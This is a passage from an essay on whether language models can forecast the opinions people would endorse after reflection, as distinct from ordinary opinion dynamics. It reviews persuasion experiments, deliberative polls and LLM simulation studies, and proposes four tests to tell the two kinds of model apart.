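In both classes, the assigned reading argued only one side, though instructors also raised objections. The researchers defend this partly by arguing that philosophers who write about the subject largely agree that it is better to eat less factory-farmed meat. If so, the class resembles what a better-informed person would encounter. But the study is then using experts' present opinion to choose which argument to teach. Having a class read an equally skilful defence of eating meat would show whether students follow the better argument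 or just the one they read most recently.

The charity class offers some evidence that students don't simply follow the reading. Its students had read Singer's argument that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life, yet they were less inclined to give up luxuries than students who had studied the ethics of eating meat. They may have resented the demand. They may also have learned something, by understanding for the first time how much they would have to give up.

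It is also unclear how long such changes last. The effect on purchases lasted at least several weeks, but the pandemic prevented the researchers from following students for longer. The researchers describe a similar experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues, in which economics students learned about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of their meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to its old level by the end of the year.

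### Ten minutes on a doorstep

The effects of some brief interventions last longer. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a method developed by gay and transgender rights campaigners. Canvassers in Miami talked to voters for about ten minutes, asking them to remember a time when someone had judged them for being different and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. Other voters, chosen at random, talked about recycling instead.

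In later surveys, which did not mention the visit, the first group was more positive about transgender people. The effect lasted at least three months and was larger than the average improvement in Americans' feelings about gay people between 1998 and 2012. The voters also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after the researchers showed them arguments from the other side. The conversation worked whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

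Arguments alone seem to change attitudes much less. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), a later set of experiments by Kalla and Broockman, compared two kinds of doorstep conversation about unauthorised immigrants. Conversations with only arguments had no detectable effect, while those in which the canvasser and the voter also exchanged personal stories, without judging each other, changed attitudes for at least four months.

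A voter who recalls his own humiliation may realize that he has been treating others in a way he would resent, which is a reason he can state and defend. On this interpretation, the story helped him apply a principle he already held, so the change is reflective. But canvassers could use the same technique for the opposite purpose. They might ask a woman to remember a time she felt unsafe, then imagine sharing a changing room with someone she believes to be a man. If both conversations work, the technique shifts people's sympathy towards whoever the canvasser chose to talk about. A fair test of reflection would present both stories to the same voter and then measure her opinion.

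### Deliberation and later national opinion

If deliberative polls approximate reflection, researchers could use them to supply the missing estimate of *q*, the probability that opinion moved in the direction of reflection. They would take the proposals on which deliberators clearly shifted, ask a national sample the same questions some years later, and count how often national opinion had moved the same way. If it had done so on 12 of 20 proposals, the estimate would be 0.6, with a margin of error of about 21 points. The real uncertainty would be greater, because answers to related questions, such as several about immigration, tend to move together.

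The control group in America in One Room allows a short version of this comparison, because its members answered the same policy questions in September 2019 and July 2020. Their opinions changed little, whereas the participants' opinions shifted substantially. Ten months is too short to say much about a historical trend, though.

Longer trends are available only for questions similar to those in the experiments, not for the same questions. Gallup asks Americans every year whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level. The share who wanted a decrease rose from 28% in 2020 to 55% in 2024, then fell to 30% in 2025. A comparison ending in 2024 would therefore show the public moving in the opposite direction from the deliberators in Dallas, while one ending in 2025 would show almost no movement. Immigration was also the issue on which moral argument theory failed most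 clearly.

The Pew Research Center found that support for laws protecting transgender people from discrimination fell from 64% of Americans in 2022 to 56% in 2025, whereas the doorstep conversations had raised support for such a law.

These comparisons suggest that public opinion can move against the result of a deliberation or a careful conversation for several years, but they don't show that the public was wrong. Border crossings rose sharply after 2020 and later fell, so a person who wanted orderly immigration throughout could have changed her answer twice without changing her principles. The deliberators of 2019 might also have changed their answers if they had met again in 2024 with new briefing materials. To tell whether opinion changed because circumstances did or because people moved away from what they would endorse on reflection, researchers would have to repeat the deliberative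 poll each time they repeat the survey.

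## What language models predict about persuasion, and tests that would separate it from reflection

Running a deliberative poll alongside every survey would be expensive. A language model would be a cheap substitute if it could predict how people's opinions change when they learn more and think longer. Models already predict some kinds of persuasion well, but they could do most of this without representing anyone's reasons.

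### Seventy survey experiments

In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others don't, and everyone answers the same questions. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 profiles of imaginary participants, along with each message and question, and asked how those people would respond. If 52% of the imaginary readers agreed with a statement and 44% of the non-readers did, the predicted effect was eight percentage points.

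An earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *AI Forecasting*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. In the published version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. It also did well on experiments that were not yet public when its training data ended, so it wasn't just remembering results.

GPT-4 was better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. The economist Steve Bickley says it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points would still correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, notes that human forecasters also overestimate effects. The model was less accurate on 15 megastudies, large studies that compare many treatments at once, but expert forecasters did no better.

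Many of these messages contain arguments, so the model may have represented how good the arguments were. It may also have relied on a message's tone or its resemblance to messages that had worked before. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to get a Covid vaccine. Bickley warns that a model can help someone choose the most effective harmful message even if it refuses to write one. A model with this skill can predict which messages will persuade people, whether those messages leave them better or worse informed.

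*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) finds little agreement on how to validate simulated participants as a way to study people. One common approach is to check that a model matches people in one setting and then use it in place of them in a related one. Going from survey experiments to what people would endorse after ideal reflection would be a very large step of this kind, and nobody could check the result against real people who had finished reflecting.

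### Changes over years

Slower changes are harder to predict. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on questions that two international survey programmes had asked in the same country in an earlier and a later year. The models predicted the full spread of answers for both years in 10,360 such pairs from 72 countries.

Suppose acceptance of divorce rose from 30% to 50%, and a model predicts 32% for the earlier year and 36% for the later one. The model gets the direction right, but it predicts only a fifth of the real change, and both predictions are closer to the earlier survey. The six models often failed in this way. Where opinion had moved at least moderately, both predictions were closer to the answers from a single year in 80 to 87% of pairs, and each was closer to its own year's answers in only 9 to 15%.

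The models' success also depended on the topic. For large shifts, they predicted the direction correctly in 82 to 94% of cases on family and life priorities, but in only about half of cases on democracy and social inequality. Shifts on democracy can be very large, as in Bangladesh, where the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018.

Moral argument theory also did best on sex and the family, so a backtest mostly about those issues would make a forecaster look better than it is. A model could succeed on them without representing any reasons, by learning that attitudes to family life have relaxed in many countries and predicting the same everywhere.

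Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, gave their models more information. They divided respondents to the World Values Survey into 28 Chinese and 23 American groups by sex, age, education and income. They trained five open models on how each group's most common answers had changed between two rounds of the survey, then had them predict the next round, from 2017 and 2018. They also gave one version three events from the years in between, matched to the question's general topic, and an assessment of how those events would affect the group. The table gives the best result for each country on questions that appeared in all three rounds, scored out of 100.

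| Country and model | Group description only | With past answers | With past answers and events |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Qwen3-14B | 59.8 | 71.2 | 81.8 |
| United States, GLM4-9B | 54.1 | 76.1 | 80.2 |

Pi and colleagues emphasise the gain over a model without access to a group's past answers. A harder test would be to beat a rule that predicts each group's most common answer will stay the same. The figures from Saha and colleagues imply that this rule would be right for about 74% of their pairs, because the most common answer often survives a large shift in opinion. The models with events matched the most common answer on 72 to 83% of single-choice questions, so much of their score may come from answers that did not change. This comparison is rough, because Saha and colleagues studied whole countries and often longer periods.

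We can also learn little from the events about why people changed their views. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly captures correlations. In one of their case studies, the event with the strongest influence on Americans' economic values was the World Economic Forum, which is an unlikely cause. In China, the Communist Party's 19th congress strongly affected views of social development. The forecast would be the same whether people learned something from the congress or learned only what the party wanted them to say.

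In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) simulated the individual users in two Twitter networks, one of about 700 people who had posted about Covid-19 and one of about 500 who had posted about the 2020 American election. At each step, a small language model received a user's profile, the user's earlier opinions and those of connected users, and produced a new opinion between −1 and 1. Over the last 30% of the period, the average error was 0.15 for the Covid-19 network and 0.12 for the election network, less than half the error of the best standard formula for social influence.

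Reasons could play almost no part in this simulation. The neighbours' opinions changed during the forecast, but the text of their posts stayed fixed, so no new argument could reach anyone. The researchers also measured opinion only by the emotional tone of a user's posts. Someone who writes that the low vaccination rate is a disgrace may get the same negative score as someone who writes that the vaccine is a disgrace. The users' profiles contributed most to accuracy, which suggests that the model mainly predicted that people would keep their usual tone.

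### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

All these models learned from what people said or did. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved a theorem about how little this reveals of what people value, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent's behaviour as a policy π, a rule for what it does in each situation. The policy comes from a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes:

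*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer sees the agent's behaviour, π, and wants to infer *R*. For every possible *R*, there is some planner that would produce exactly π, so even a complete record of what the agent would do in every situation rules out no *R*.

Suppose a man eats cake every evening. He may want cake and be perfectly rational. He may want above all to avoid cake, but be so irrational that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Or he may want nothing and eat cake purely out of habit. Most people would say that he likes cake but cares more about his health, and has a weak will. All four explanations predict that he will eat cake tomorrow.

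Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the absurd ones, because the absurd ones are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. They need little more than a description of what the man does. The sensible explanation is probably more complex, because it also has to distinguish his mistakes from his aims. An observer therefore has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. One such assumption is that if the man regrets the cake the next morning, eating it was probably a mistake by his own standards.

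For historical opinion, π is the record of what people thought, and *R* is what they would endorse on reflection. The planner is everything that led from *R* to π, including argument, schooling, party loyalty and social pressure. We could interpret the record as opinion always moving towards what people would endorse (*q* = 1) or always moving away from it (*q* = 0). Both interpretations fit every survey ever taken, and both can predict the same answers to the next one. The tracking assumption is therefore normative, and a better backtest score is no evidence for it.

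However, language models learn not only from survey answers but also from apologies, memoirs of former believers, and many arguments about what counts as a mistake. These texts are useful because they record which opinions people later rejected. But writing an apology is also behaviour, and someone who recants at a show trial may write the same sentences as someone who recants after reading the evidence. Training therefore needs other information to determine which of them the model should learn from.

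The theorem doesn't make all assumptions equally doubtful. We usually work out correctly what our friends want because we assume they are roughly like us. Researchers need assumptions that people would accept even if they disagree about whether history shows moral progress.

### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) built on the fairly modest assumption that people judge better when they have had longer to think. A careful judgment can take hours, so researchers can't collect many of them. The team proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then training a system on both to predict the slow ones.

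The method works like film recommendations. If two people give similar quick answers to most questions, and one of them has thought longer about another question, her answer to it is a clue to what the other would say after the same amount of thought.

The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some judgments were about whether political statements were true, and others were about estimation problems, where people work out a rough quantity from what they already know. The researchers say the data had serious limitations, and they published the report partly to help others avoid their mistakes.

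Both tasks have correct answers, so researchers can check whether thinking longer makes people more accurate. On a moral question, they could find out whether thinking longer changes people's minds, but not whether the change is an improvement.

More recent work uses larger datasets but aims to predict how people respond in experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved predictions for studies the models had not seen. This training rewards a model for matching participants' answers, whether or not the participants had thought about them.

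No study seems to have applied the original design to moral questions, although suitable data exist. Deliberative polls provide before-and-after answers from the same people, and the experiment in which a chatbot questioned participants before a discussion provides them at lower cost.

### Four tests and what they assume

Researchers could use such data, and some other cases, to test whether a model has learned only how opinion spreads (a model of dynamics) or has also learned what people would approve of on reflection (a model of endorsement). Each of the four tests below compares these two imaginary models. In most of the tests, researchers would ask for both a forecast of how many people will hold an opinion and an estimate of how many would endorse it on reflection.

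| Test | Expected from a model of dynamics | Expected from a model of endorsement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known propaganda | The endorsement estimate follows the propaganda | The forecast follows it, but the endorsement estimate does not | Proposal |
| New deliberative polls | Little change, or more of the national trend | The right shifts on particular proposals | Proposal |
| Same argument, different speaker | Both figures depend on the speaker | Only the forecast depends on the speaker | Run on people, but only a proposal for endorsement estimates |
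| Telling people where an opinion came from | Loyal and confident people keep it | People with other good grounds keep it | Proposal |

Each of these tests includes a normative assumption, so none is an exception to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. For example, the test with different speakers assumes that a politician's party is no reason to accept an argument. But people can examine this assumption separately, and it is much easier to accept than the assumption that opinion has generally moved in the right direction.

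### Propaganda whose effect is known

For the propaganda test, researchers could describe Germany in January 1933 to a model, say who would control the schools, and ask it to forecast the views of the children of the time and estimate what they would endorse on reflection. They could check the forecast against later surveys of Germans born in the 1930s. A model of dynamics has no basis for a separate endorsement estimate, so it would probably repeat the forecast. A model of endorsement should predict both the rise in antisemitism and that better information would undo it.

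Choosing the case requires a moral judgment, because someone has to decide that Nazi teaching moved children away from what they would endorse on reflection. Hardly anyone will dispute that judgment, but relying on such clear cases limits the test. The main reason to aim at idealized endorsement is to correct errors that people today don't recognise, and researchers can't include those among the known cases. They could instead choose cases of persuasion that relied on false factual claims, such as the Rwandan station's reports of a Tutsi plot. This requires less moral judgment but leaves out errors that don't depend on facts.

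A model may also pass by repeating today's verdict. Any model trained on modern history can condemn Nazi Germany, whether or not it could have reached that judgment from the facts available in 1933. A model trained only on older text could not repeat today's verdict, but ProgressGym's century models were not trained only on older text.

A simpler solution is to invent a country, a minority and a ministry of propaganda. Some of the ministry's claims should be true, as the Nazi regime's warnings about smoking were. Researchers could include evidence about each claim without stating what to conclude from it. A model that has only learned to reject propaganda would then reject the true claims along with the false ones. Invented cases are less realistic, but researchers can produce hundreds of them and change one detail at a time.

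### Deliberative polls the model has not seen

The results of America in One Room have been public for years, so a model may have memorized them. A fair test would need a new deliberative poll. Before the event, researchers would give the model the briefing materials and the participants' first answers, and publish its predictions for each proposal.

Researchers should compare these predictions with simple rules. In Dallas, the rule that Democrats and Republicans move closer together would have been right on most of the polarized proposals. But it would not have predicted which party would move more, or that Democrats would turn against the savings bond. A model of what people would endorse on reflection should be able to predict such a change because the case for the proposal was weak.

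If participants partly conform to their groups, a model could also do well by predicting how small groups behave. To check for this, researchers could ask the model for one forecast based only on the briefing materials and another based only on a description of the participants. If the materials add nothing to accuracy, the model is probably not using the arguments. If they help, it may be using them, though it could still be predicting which arguments seem convincing rather than which are sound.

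A low score would be ambiguous too. A model that perfectly predicted what people would endorse on reflection would have scored badly on the imaginary London poll of 1750, in which nobody proposed abolishing the slave trade, because it would have predicted their views after much more reflection than the weekend allowed. Researchers would also need many events, since each provides only a few independent results.

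### The same argument from another speaker

Tappin and his colleagues have already varied arguments and party cues in experiments on people. Running a similar design on a model's endorsement estimates would cost little because it requires no participants.

The argument also has to vary. Otherwise a model that always answers 50% would pass, since its answer never depends on the speaker. Researchers could write a sound argument for a pension reform, then a version in which the conclusion rests on an obvious error of arithmetic, and present each as coming from the leader of the voters' own party or of the other party. These are invented endorsement estimates for support among one party's voters:

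| Argument | Speaker | Model of dynamics | Model of endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Own leader | 62% | 60% |
| Sound | Other party's leader | 48% | 60% |
| With the error | Own leader | 61% | 45% |
| With the error | Other party's leader | 47% | 45% |

The dynamics model's estimates differ by 14 points between speakers and by one point between arguments. Estimates from the endorsement model do not change with the speaker, but they differ by 15 points between arguments.

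Sometimes the speaker is a good reason to believe a claim, such as when an epidemiologist has a record of correct predictions. The test should therefore use arguments that readers can check for themselves. Developers could also train a model to ignore names, and it would then pass without having learned anything about reflection. Researchers could make that shortcut harder by leaving out the name and writing the argument in a party's typical vocabulary, which a model of dynamics would still recognise.

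### Telling people where their opinion came from

Bernard Williams asked whether people would keep a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. To put a version of this question to people, researchers could first shift opinion on an issue with a message from a party leader. Some weeks later, they would tell a random half of the participants what had happened, including that the opposite message had moved other people the other way. The model would have to predict beforehand who would keep the new opinion.

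The test needs the half who are not told because opinions also drift back by themselves. Suppose the message raised support for a tariff from 40% to 48%. When the researchers ask again, support is 46% among those who were not told and 41% among those who were. Two points of the original rise have faded, and the explanation has removed another five. A model of dynamics would predict that the most loyal partisans keep the opinion, while a model of endorsement would predict that the people who keep it are those who had found other evidence that the tariff would work.

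Participants may not behave as reflective people would. Some may keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false, which psychologists call belief perseverance. Others might drop a well-supported opinion because they resent having been manipulated. Giving participants good evidence on both sides along with the explanation would reduce these problems, but then the organisers again have to choose the materials. The test can also cover only fairly harmless opinions, because it would be wrong to give people vicious beliefs for an experiment.

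Models may not yet be able to predict this for individuals. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports a study of digital twins, which simulate particular people, and says the twins do not yet replicate those people's views. Researchers could start by predicting which groups will keep the opinion, such as people who already knew something about trade.

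The test would also become less useful if developers trained their models on it. Given enough examples, a model of dynamics could learn to predict what people do after learning where an opinion came from, just as it could learn to predict other behaviour. It might learn, for instance, that people over sixty usually keep the opinion and that students usually drop it, and score well without representing whether anyone had good grounds for keeping or dropping it.
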